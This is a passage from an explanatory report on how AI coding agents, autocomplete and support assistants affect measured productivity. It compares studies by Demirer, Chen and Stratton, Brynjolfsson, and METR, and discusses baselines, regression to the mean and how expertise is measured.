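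Timing can also distort the estimate, because people tend to pick up a new tool when they start something big. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a brief burst of commits and no reliable long-run gain. Developers who began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Docker itself may increase commits, so 23% is roughly the most that adopting at a busy time could add to an apparent AI gain.

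Demirer and colleagues' matched comparison found that autocomplete raised commits by 35.9% and interactive agents by 109.1%, and that autonomous agents added commits equal to 33.6% of the number the developer used to make. They treat the autocomplete result as confirmation that their method agrees with the company trials, which had a headline gain of 26%. But the 26% counts pull requests, while the 35.9% counts commits. The trials found 13.6% more commits and 26.1% more pull requests, whereas the matched comparison found 35.9% more commits and only 11.0% more pull requests. The trials are too imprecise to rule out agreement on pull requests, but the gap in commits is about twice its standard error. The trials therefore support the matching method less than the similar headline numbers suggest.

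The percentages are also averages across people, so a beginner's gain counts as much as an expert's. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. In the data, the least active developers had by far the largest gains from interactive agents. When developers are split into tenths by their activity before adopting, the busiest tenth made only 11.6% more commits. That gain is much closer than the headline 109% to the 19% slowdown that METR measured among experienced developers. A company whose output comes mostly from a few very active engineers should expect a gain closer to 11.6%.

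### Gain over no AI and gain over the previous tool

Demirer and colleagues report cumulative gains in commits of about 40% for autocomplete, 140% for interactive agents and 180% for autonomous agents. If these figures could be divided to compare each generation with the last, commits would be 71% higher with interactive agents than with autocomplete (2.4 ÷ 1.4), and autonomous agents would add another 17%.

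The division doesn't work, because the cumulative figures are plain sums: 35.9 + 109.1 gives 145.0, and adding 33.6 gives 178.6. The three parts have different baselines. For autocomplete, the baseline is how much the developer did in 2022 before adopting it, when hardly anyone had AI help. For interactive agents, it is how much the developer did in the 11 weeks before adopting one in 2025, when many people already used autocomplete or a chatbot. The answer depends on how many did:

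| What agent adopters used before | Gain over no AI | Gain over autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone used autocomplete | 184% | 109% |
| Nobody used AI | 109% | 54% |
| Not specified (the published sum) | 145% | 80%, if divided |

In the first row, the two gains multiply (1.359 × 2.091 = 2.84). In the second row, 109% is already the gain over no AI, so the improvement over autocomplete is 2.091 ÷ 1.359 = 1.54. The true values probably lie between the two rows. The 80% differs from the 71% above only because the published totals are rounded.

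The first two rows also assume that autocomplete would have helped the 2025 adopters as much as it helped the 2022 adopters, who were different people. Before adopting, the autocomplete group averaged about 18 commits a week and the agent groups about 6. Among the agents, Claude Code raised commits by 199%, Codex by 94% and Copilot's agent mode by 43%. For Copilot alone, the measured gain went from 36% in 2022 to 43% in 2025, so most of the apparent increase between generations comes from rival products and the people who chose them.

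The comparison is more direct for autonomous agents, because adopters' hand-supervised work and agent-written work are measured against the same baseline. Among Codex adopters, commits outside the agent's own pull requests rose by 94.3%, and the agent's commits added another 31.0% of the baseline. Agent-written work therefore made total commits about 16% higher than they would be without it (2.253 ÷ 1.943), assuming developers did not hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves. If they did, the agent reduced their own commits, and the 16% overstates what it added. Demirer and colleagues have no control group for the agent-written part, because nobody had such commits before adopting.

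The gain also depends on when it was measured. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, it fell and then levelled off under Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Copilot's autocomplete had no such rise in 2022, when its model did not change. The 109% gain therefore applies to the models of 2025, and the gain from the agents of late 2026 could be quite different.

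### From commits to releases

Developers combine commits into pull requests and pull requests into projects, and eventually publish a release, which is a version for people to use. Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at each stage. The table gives changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with Docker for comparison.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
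|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 182.6% |
| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% | 67.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 22.1% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | not measured | 12.4% |

The often-quoted contrast between 180% more commits and 30% more releases compares different sets of tools. The 30% figure combines the gains from autocomplete and interactive agents only, because autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves. For the same two kinds of tool, the increase in commits is 145%.

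The drop from commits to releases is still large, and the evidence for any gain in releases is weak. Demirer and colleagues write that Docker's effects are much smaller than those of AI tools at every stage. This is true of interactive agents for code, commits and pull requests, but Docker's gains in files, pull requests and releases are larger than autocomplete's. If all of Docker's 12.4% rise in releases reflects people adopting tools at busy times, only about 8 points of the interactive agents' 20.3% rise remain, and chance could explain those. The remainder is larger if Docker itself helps people ship software, which is plausible.

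The way Demirer and colleagues count releases can push their estimate up or down. Each week, they count how many of the projects a developer worked on over the past 12 weeks published a release. A developer who contributes to more projects gets a higher count, even if those projects would have published anyway. But the researchers also had to exclude everyone with no releases before adoption, because a percentage gain can't be calculated from zero. This removes most developers, including anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time.

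To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and human work such as review. If the earlier stage produces G times as much and the human work stays the same, the next stage produces:

- gain at the next stage = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the 0.75 and the power of −3 to fit the autocomplete results. The 0.75 means that the earlier stage's output matters about three times as much as the human work. The −3 means that the two are poor substitutes for each other, so extra code adds little without extra review. Given the measured result of 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula predicts gains of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, all fairly close to the autocomplete column.

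By the same formula, even unlimited code would raise files by only 59% and releases by about 9%, practically the same as 3.28 times as much code would. Interactive agents' 20% is above that limit for releases, which fits the view of Demirer and colleagues that agents also help with later stages. They call the model highly stylised. It holds human effort fixed, though a developer who saves time on coding could spend it on review. It also starts from lines of code, a measure that also rose by 183% among Docker adopters.

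App store data can help show whether new apps reach users. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. This is a before-and-after comparison of a whole market. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to try them, and the data don't show which.

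### Firms that adopted later

Most professional software stays inside companies and never reaches a public app store. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026), both at Harvard, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using about 300 million records of code changes, project tasks and calendar events. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

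The baseline is other firms that adopted AI later or not at all. Suppose firm A starts using an AI tool in March and firm B in September. From March to August, the estimated gain is the change in A's code output minus the change in B's. Once B adopts the tool, it is no longer a valid control, and firms that have not yet adopted must replace it. If B stayed in the comparison, its own gains would be subtracted from those of firms that adopted after it, and the estimate for those firms would be too low.

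In a related analysis, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the start of its business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They compared each worker's monthly results with that worker's usual level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone that month, such as a slow December. This removes lasting differences between workers, but it can't remove a trend that affects only the early adopters.

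Chen and Stratton argue that such a trend is unlikely, because the time a firm takes to buy software depends on security checks, legal approval and pilots, and has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The argument would fail if firms rushed approval because they were expanding their engineering teams. If staff at firms without a licence used AI on personal accounts, the measured gain would be too small. For agents, many of the comparison firms probably already had AI assistants, so the estimate may be closer to the gain over the previous tool than the gain over no AI.

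Chen and Stratton found that AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the gain in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant. The table compares these results with the other studies' figures for the same two measures.

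| Study | Tool | Baseline | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Colleagues without it | 13.6% | 26.1% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete | Similar developers a year earlier | 35.9% | 11.0% |
| Chen and Stratton | AI assistants | Firms yet to adopt | 9% | 5% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Interactive agents | Similar developers a year earlier | 109.1% | 65.5% |
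| Chen and Stratton | Agents | Firms yet to adopt | 20% | 23% |

Much of the difference between 109% and 20% may come from which people each study includes. Demirer and colleagues study people who demonstrably used an agent, while Chen and Stratton average over all engineers at a firm that bought one, which is closer to measuring the effect of access. If agents raised each user's commits by 109% and left everyone else's unchanged, a firm where about 18% of engineers used them would see a 20% rise. Chen and Stratton say partial take-up is the likely reason their estimates are lower than others. Employees of large firms also differ from people who post code publicly, many of whom contribute only occasionally.

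Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and whole projects marked as complete in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. Teams usually close a Jira task only when the code is in use, so a closed task is closer to a finished product than a pull request is. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted assistants or agents, but neither rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. For agents, the margin of error rules out a gain above 12%, but the gain could still be 10% or nothing.

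Chen and Stratton checked whether engineers were closing the same number of tasks but bigger ones, which would make the count misleading. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted length did not change. Firms also did not use the faster coding to cut staff. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

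The extra code seems to have piled up at review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The August 2026 version covers more firms and finds that agents, unlike the earlier assistants, create a bottleneck at review. A firm would record a 23% gain from agents if it counted only pull requests, but might record none if it counted completed Jira tasks.

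## Customer support agents and whether beginners gain most

Chen and Stratton averaged the effect of AI over every engineer at a firm, and an average can combine a large gain for some people with none for others. Some of the most detailed evidence on who gains comes from customer support, where software records every conversation and managers already count the problems each person solves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 human agents who answered customers' chats at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. It found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most.

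### A tool that arrived at different times

The staff, most of them in the Philippines, gave technical help to American small-business owners in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and staff followed 38% of them on average.

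The company switched the tool on for most users during the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour session, and only two people ran the sessions, so colleagues on the same team got the tool at different times. In an average team, 5% of staff had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. These delays let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a comparison over time, with staff who did not have the tool as the baseline. Their data give three different gains, depending on the baseline:

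| Baseline | Solved per hour without AI | Solved per hour with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who never got the tool | 1.7 | 2.5 | 47% |
| Staff who later got it, before they had it | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Each worker's own level, adjusted for the month and time in the job | 1.97 | 2.27 | 15% |

The 47% figure is too high partly because the staff who got the tool were already solving more problems before they had it. The 25% figure includes any improvement that came from a few more months of experience in the job. The 15% figure is the only one adjusted for both.

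Most of the gain came from agents handling more chats. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and because agents often handle several chats at once, the number they handled per hour rose by about 15%. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

Managers chose who got the tool and when, which could still distort the 15% estimate. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each worker's start date with the date when the first person on that worker's team got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of the individual. The estimate rose to 0.55 extra problems per hour, or about 28%. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers. The researchers did not know who was in its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all staff who lacked the tool. Older figures from the 2023 working paper, a 14% average gain and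 34% for novices, still circulate.

### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked staff by skill, based on their speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction before they got the tool, and divided them into fifths. The least skilled fifth solved 0.5 more problems per hour with AI, a gain of 36%. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and the share of problems they solved and their satisfaction scores fell slightly.

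The results by time in the job were similar. With AI, people with less than a month's experience solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Staff who had AI from their first day reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a level that took staff who never had it eight to ten months to reach.

### A colleague's know-how

The AI company trained GPT-3 further on customer conversations labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents. Those agents tended, for example, to ask more questions before proposing a fix. Beginners who followed the tool's suggestions were therefore partly copying them. This could also explain why the best agents gained so little, since the tool was suggesting methods they already used.

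The 36% gain for low-skilled staff who had AI is relative to similar staff without it, whose main coaching was a brief weekly session with a manager. A company that already teaches its experts' methods well would have a stronger baseline and probably a smaller gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test this, because no group received the best performers' advice without the AI.

In a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the control group had more help. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random half had an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Both groups could search a library of standard replies and procedures. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by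 7.9% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%, compared with 8.5% in the American company. The reply library may explain part of that difference. Other possible reasons are that Alibaba's chats were mostly about refunds and deliveries and lasted about eight minutes, that company rules fixed which solutions staff could offer, and that staff used the assistant's suggestions in only about 29% of chats on an average day.

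Workers may also keep skills they learn from an AI tool. When the American company's assistant crashed, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. But if staff do learn from the tool, their performance during an outage is a different baseline from their performance before they had it. A company that measured AI's value by switching it off for a week would miss the gains that staff kept without it.

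### Evidence that AI narrows skill gaps

Many researchers have concluded that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers by supplying what the weaker ones lack. Noy and Zhang found larger gains among weaker writers. In the BCG trial, consultants who started in the lower half for performance improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. In the company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, newer developers gained more from Copilot than experienced ones.

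In these studies, employers had already chosen people for similar jobs, or researchers had recruited only graduates. To study a wider range of people, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, between September and November 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. One group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the other had completed more than half. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

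Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834, which shrank the gap to 0.139. Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone questions about the same problem. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than less educated people who had not, but 0.200 lower than more educated people who had also used it. AI narrowed the gap in assisted work much more than the gap in what people could do alone. An employer whose staff will always have the tool may care mainly about assisted work, but a school would also want to know what students can do without it.

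### Evidence that experts do better

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found the opposite pattern in programming. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code and ran it on public GitHub projects from 2019 to 2024. For about 100,000 American developers, they compared each person's commits across quarters, after allowing for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI-written code to 29%, the American average at the end of 2024, was associated with a 3.6% rise in quarterly commits. Among senior developers the rise was 6.2%. Early-career developers had no statistically significant gain, although newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

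Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That is plausible, but people may also use more AI in the quarters when they happen to be busiest. The researchers warned in an earlier version of the paper that their design was "not optimized for identifying causal effects". Classifier errors probably make their estimates too small. The data also end before the coding agents of 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers gained most from those agents.

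Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers those newer tools, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant with no programming experience could be rated an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce. The model also judged whether the session had succeeded, and the strictest measure required evidence such as passing tests. By that measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The researchers compared only sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, by people in similar occupations.

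These rates do not show that experts gain more from Claude Code, because nobody measured how the same people would have done without it. Suppose novices would have succeeded at 2% of these tasks alone and experts at 25%. Novices succeeded at 15% with Claude Code and experts at 33%, so novices would have gained 13 percentage points and experts 8. Different guesses about unaided work could reverse the order.

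Another weakness of the ratings is that the expertise score and the result come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A user may look less expert in a session that is going badly for other reasons, which would make expertise seem to matter more than it does.

Skill with AI may matter more than schooling or subject knowledge. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned 179 students at Texas A&M University to study large language models for three days, with the free version of ChatGPT or with any other resources. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48%. Skill at prompting the model and checking its answers predicted who gained from ChatGPT, while grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not.

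The result is tentative. Twenty students dropped out from the control group and only nine from the ChatGPT group, and the analysis covers only those who finished. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of skill with AI inconsistently, in one place as the students' own assessment and in another as something they inferred from behaviour.

### How luck can make weak performers seem to gain most

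Suppose two people have the same true ability and would each score 60 on a test on an average day. Without AI, one has a bad day and scores 50, while the other has a good day and scores 70. With AI, both score 65.

| Person | True ability | Score without AI | Score with AI | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 60 | 50 | 65 | +15 | +5 |
| Lucky | 60 | 70 | 65 | −5 | +5 |

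AI helped both people equally, but a researcher who uses the first test to measure both skill and improvement will conclude that it helps weak performers and harms strong ones. This error comes from regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next scores tend to be closer to average.

Less extreme luck can produce the same error. The measured gain is the score with AI minus the score without it, so good luck in the unaided score raises measured skill and lowers measured gain by the same amount. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in unaided scores and AI helps everyone equally, people who score 10 points higher unaided will appear to gain 2 points less on average.

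Measuring skill and improvement with different tests solves this problem. In the example, both people would average about 60 on a second unaided test, so the measured gain would be 5 points for each.

Whether weaker performers appear to gain most from AI can depend on whether skill and gain are measured on the same cases. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. When they used the same cases to measure skill and gain, each extra point of error without AI was associated with 0.357 points more improvement, a highly significant link. When they used separate cases, the link was not distinguishable from zero. Years of experience and earlier use of AI tools also did not predict who gained.

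Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the same data with a larger group of 227 radiologists. For each X-ray case, Martin measured a radiologist's skill only from their unaided readings of other patients, so an unlucky reading could inflate the apparent gain on that case but could not also lower the radiologist's measured skill.

AI raised average accuracy only from 90.09% to 90.61%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.34 percentage points less, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The link between skill and improvement was clearer after Martin allowed for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less. That is more than the average gain, so the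 more accurate radiologists gained roughly nothing. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better-calibrated ones gained more, perhaps because they knew when to take the AI's advice.

So some of the advantage for weaker performers remained after the correction. But Martin did not preregister the analysis and had co-written the earlier study whose pattern it tested. In a subset of 140 radiologists, chosen to resemble Yu and colleagues' sample, neither link was statistically significant.

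### How far luck affects the customer support results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked staff on work from the same period that served as the baseline for their gains, so luck in that period could make weaker staff appear to gain more. To check for this, they plotted the raw output of strong, middling and weak staff before and after the tool arrived. Luck alone would have made the strong group decline, but all three groups improved, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It could still have exaggerated the difference between weak and strong staff. The results by time in the job are safer because a start date does not depend on having a good or bad month.

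In trials with a control group, researchers can also sort both groups by the same early scores, and changes due to luck should then be equal with and without AI. Ni and colleagues sorted Alibaba's staff by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. They estimate that access to the assistant raised the lowest fifth's ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28.

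Those estimates look too large at both ends. The lowest fifth of staff with AI went from an average rating of 2.18 before the trial to 2.98 during it, a rise of 0.80. An AI effect of 0.81 would mean that the lowest fifth without AI did not recover at all. That would be odd, because customers rate only 15% of chats, so bad luck probably put some staff in the lowest fifth. Ni and colleagues' equations adjust for each worker's usual rating and each day's average, but not for a rebound among the lowest fifth. Some of the 0.81 may therefore be ratings recovering after bad luck, and some of the 0.28 may be ratings falling after good luck. This check is rough, because the raw averages and the estimates weight staff differently.

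Other evidence of harm to the top fifth of staff is less affected by luck, because it comes from a measure that was not used to sort them. With access to the assistant, their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led top performers to switch between chats more often, which left customers waiting.

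### Three meanings of expertise

Studies that disagree about whether experts gain more from AI often measure different kinds of expertise. One is skill at the job, which is how well someone does a type of work without help. Another is familiarity with the project, which is how well they know a particular company, product or codebase. A third is skill with AI, which is how well they instruct a model and check its answers. A senior engineer who has just joined a team may be skilled at the job but unfamiliar with the project and unskilled with AI.

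Skill at the job reduces the speedup from AI, while skill with AI increases it. When two people take equally long with AI, the one who is slower by hand gains more. But an expert may also be better at catching the model's mistakes. If AI cuts an expert's time from 30 minutes to 10 and a beginner's from 60 to 40, the expert becomes 3 times as fast and the beginner only 1.5 times. Claims that AI narrows skill gaps tend to come from work where a beginner can use a suggestion almost unchanged, such as customer support or generic writing.

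| Study | How it measured expertise | Closest meaning | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Past performance | Skill at the job | Less skilled staff |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Time in the job | Skill at the job and familiarity with the company | Newer staff |
| Ni and colleagues | Past customer ratings | Skill at the job | Lower-rated staff |
| Martin | Accuracy on other X-rays | Skill at the job | Less accurate radiologists, after allowing for calibration |
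| Daniotti and colleagues | Career stage on GitHub | Skill at the job | Senior developers |
| Cruces and colleagues | Schooling | None of the three | Less educated people |
| Anthropic | A model's rating of each transcript | Knowledge of the task, mixed with skill with AI | Unknown, because there was no baseline without AI |
| Anand and Idan | Prompting and checking | Skill with AI | Students skilled with AI |

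None of these studies isolates familiarity with a project. Time in the job is the closest measure, but general skill grows over the same months. Familiarity could reduce the gain from AI, because someone who knows the code may need only minutes to make a change that would take a newcomer a day. It could also increase the gain by helping that person give precise instructions and notice errors. Becker's team tested AI with experts who knew their own code, but included no newcomers for comparison.

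## METR's first trial: experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, ran its trial partly to learn when AI might start to speed up AI research. Its earlier work suggested that models could do programming tasks that take a person one to two hours, but a computer could score those tasks automatically. To see what happened on ordinary work, Becker and colleagues recruited developers who maintained large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and each developer had made about 1,500 commits to theirs.

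### How the trial worked

The 16 developers all followed the same procedure:

1. They listed real work waiting to be done on their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. Programmers call these items issues. METR asked for issues of two hours or less where possible.
2. They forecast how long each issue would take them with AI and without it.
3. METR then randomly marked each issue as AI allowed or AI not allowed, usually with a simulated coin toss.
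4. They worked through the issues in any order, usually recording their screens. They submitted each change to the project for review and made any corrections the reviewer wanted.
5. They reported how many minutes they had actively worked on each issue, before and after review.

The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they listed the issues before each was randomly assigned, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI or improve the result by splitting one issue into several.

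METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished issue but thought it might tempt people to split up their work or accept lower quality. Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, but this was equally true of issues with and without AI.

METR also gave developers Cursor subscriptions and basic training in a 30-minute call. Cursor's AI agent could search a project, edit files and run commands. Developers could use other AI tools instead, or none. In the recordings METR analysed, they did not prompt an AI model on 16% of the issues where AI was allowed.

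### What developers expected and what the clock showed

Issues took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate predictions, but their predictions were further off than the developers'. The table applies each figure to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

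| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed | Output per hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 | 1.64 times |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 | 1.32 times |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Measured result | 119 | 0.84 times |

Explaining its choice of headline, METR (2025) describes the gap between what developers believed and what it measured as the stronger finding. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but is far from a 20% time saving. METR considered leading with "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but decided against it. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and playing down a measured slowdown would have meant trusting their expectations over the data.

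The estimates before and after the trial are not quite comparable. Beforehand, developers estimated a time in minutes for each issue. Afterwards, they gave one estimate of AI's effect across all their issues. METR's instructions also called the study a "Human Uplift Pilot" and mentioned that participants might like to know whether AI really sped them up, which may have led some to overestimate the benefit. But this effect would have to be large to explain why developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%.

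Developers were still fairly good at predicting which issues would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea where AI would help, because AI did not slow them down on the issues where they forecast a saving of a third or more. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on how long their work took. This error is hard to correct from experience because a developer who has finished an issue with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand.

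### An expert as the baseline

One of the issues came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function for splitting text into sentences treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin toss assigned the issue to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

To save time on that issue, a developer using AI would have had to finish in under 24 minutes, including the time to write a prompt, wait for an answer and check it. The people who finished in Peng's control group took an average of 161 minutes on an unfamiliar program, so AI could have saved much more time there.

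Familiarity also seemed to matter within METR's trial. For about half of the issues, developers rated beforehand how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues regard the evidence on familiarity as moderate because splitting 246 issues into groups leaves few in each. The trial had no newcomers to the code for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from familiarity.

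### METR's candidate explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The five likely causes were the developers' familiarity with the projects, the projects' size, the AI's unreliability, its lack of information about unwritten rules, and the developers' optimism about AI.

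The AI's unreliability was the easiest problem to see. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

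Maintainers also know things about their projects that nobody has written down. One said that a certain line had to stay so the software would still work with older data, and that this was hard to convey to a model. METR's *Research Update* (2025) supports the point with another experiment, in which AI agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because of problems with tests, formatting or general quality. An automatic benchmark checks only whether the code works, so it can give a high score to code that a maintainer would still have to spend time fixing.

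The slowdown lasted because developers were optimistic about AI and apparently didn't notice that it was slowing them down. They could stop using it whenever they liked, so if they had noticed, they should have gone back to working without it, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero.

Two of the unclear causes affect whether lost time means lost productivity. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They got more done in the longer time if the extra lines were useful tests or features, but not if the code was just wordier. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been willing to give up some speed for easier work, a benefit that completion times don't capture.

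Becker and colleagues found little sign that faults in the experiment produced the result:

- **Cheating:** Developers used AI on 3 of 54 recorded issues where METR had ruled it out.
- **An unfamiliar editor:** Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it.
- **Inaccurate timekeeping:** On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports.
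- **Unreviewed work:** Reviewers had not yet looked at 27 of the changes when the trial ended, so METR filled in the time for corrections with averages. Extreme assumptions about that time changed the slowdown to 14% or 23%.

### Little practice with Cursor

A common objection was that the developers had not learned to use Cursor. Willison (2025), a software blogger, pointed out that 56% of them had never used it and suggested that the trial had mostly measured a steep learning curve. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI.

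Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and still got faster, so inexperience can't explain why this result was different. More than 90% of METR's developers had used chatbots before, and most already worked in VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on. Rush agreed that the trial could not rule out that some skills take hundreds of hours to learn.

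The trial's data give the objection little support. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues did not shrink the slowdown. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience with Cursor and had used it for more than 100 hours. AI slowed that developer down, and adding their issues to the over-50-hours group, which had contained only one developer, moves the group's estimate from a 25% speedup to roughly zero. With so few developers in the group, neither estimate is strong evidence about experienced users in general.

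Rush also suggested that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at programming without it. A trial with very experienced AI users could then find a larger gain partly because their unaided work, which serves as the baseline, had become slower. Testing novices instead would understate how much the tool helps practised users. Willison accepted that no single cause was likely to explain the result, but his preferred explanation was the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

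### Four headlines from one data set

METR published the time for every issue, and researchers can summarise those times in more than one way. To get the "average on the log scale", they average the logarithms of the times in each group and convert the difference between the groups back into a percentage. On this scale a doubling and a halving cancel out, whatever the length of the task. The "ratio of total hours" compares the hours spent in each group, so long tasks count for more. If the groups differ in size, as METR's do, it compares the average hours per issue.

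- average on the log scale = e^(average log time with AI − average log time without AI) − 1
- ratio of total hours = average time with AI ÷ average time without AI − 1

The two can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented case in which AI doubles the time for a short task and cuts a quarter off a long one:

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
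| Long | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Total | 220 | 190 | 0.86 |

On the log scale, the average time ratio is √(2 × 0.75) = 1.22, so AI makes a typical task 22% slower. But it reduces total hours, and therefore the wage bill, by 14%.

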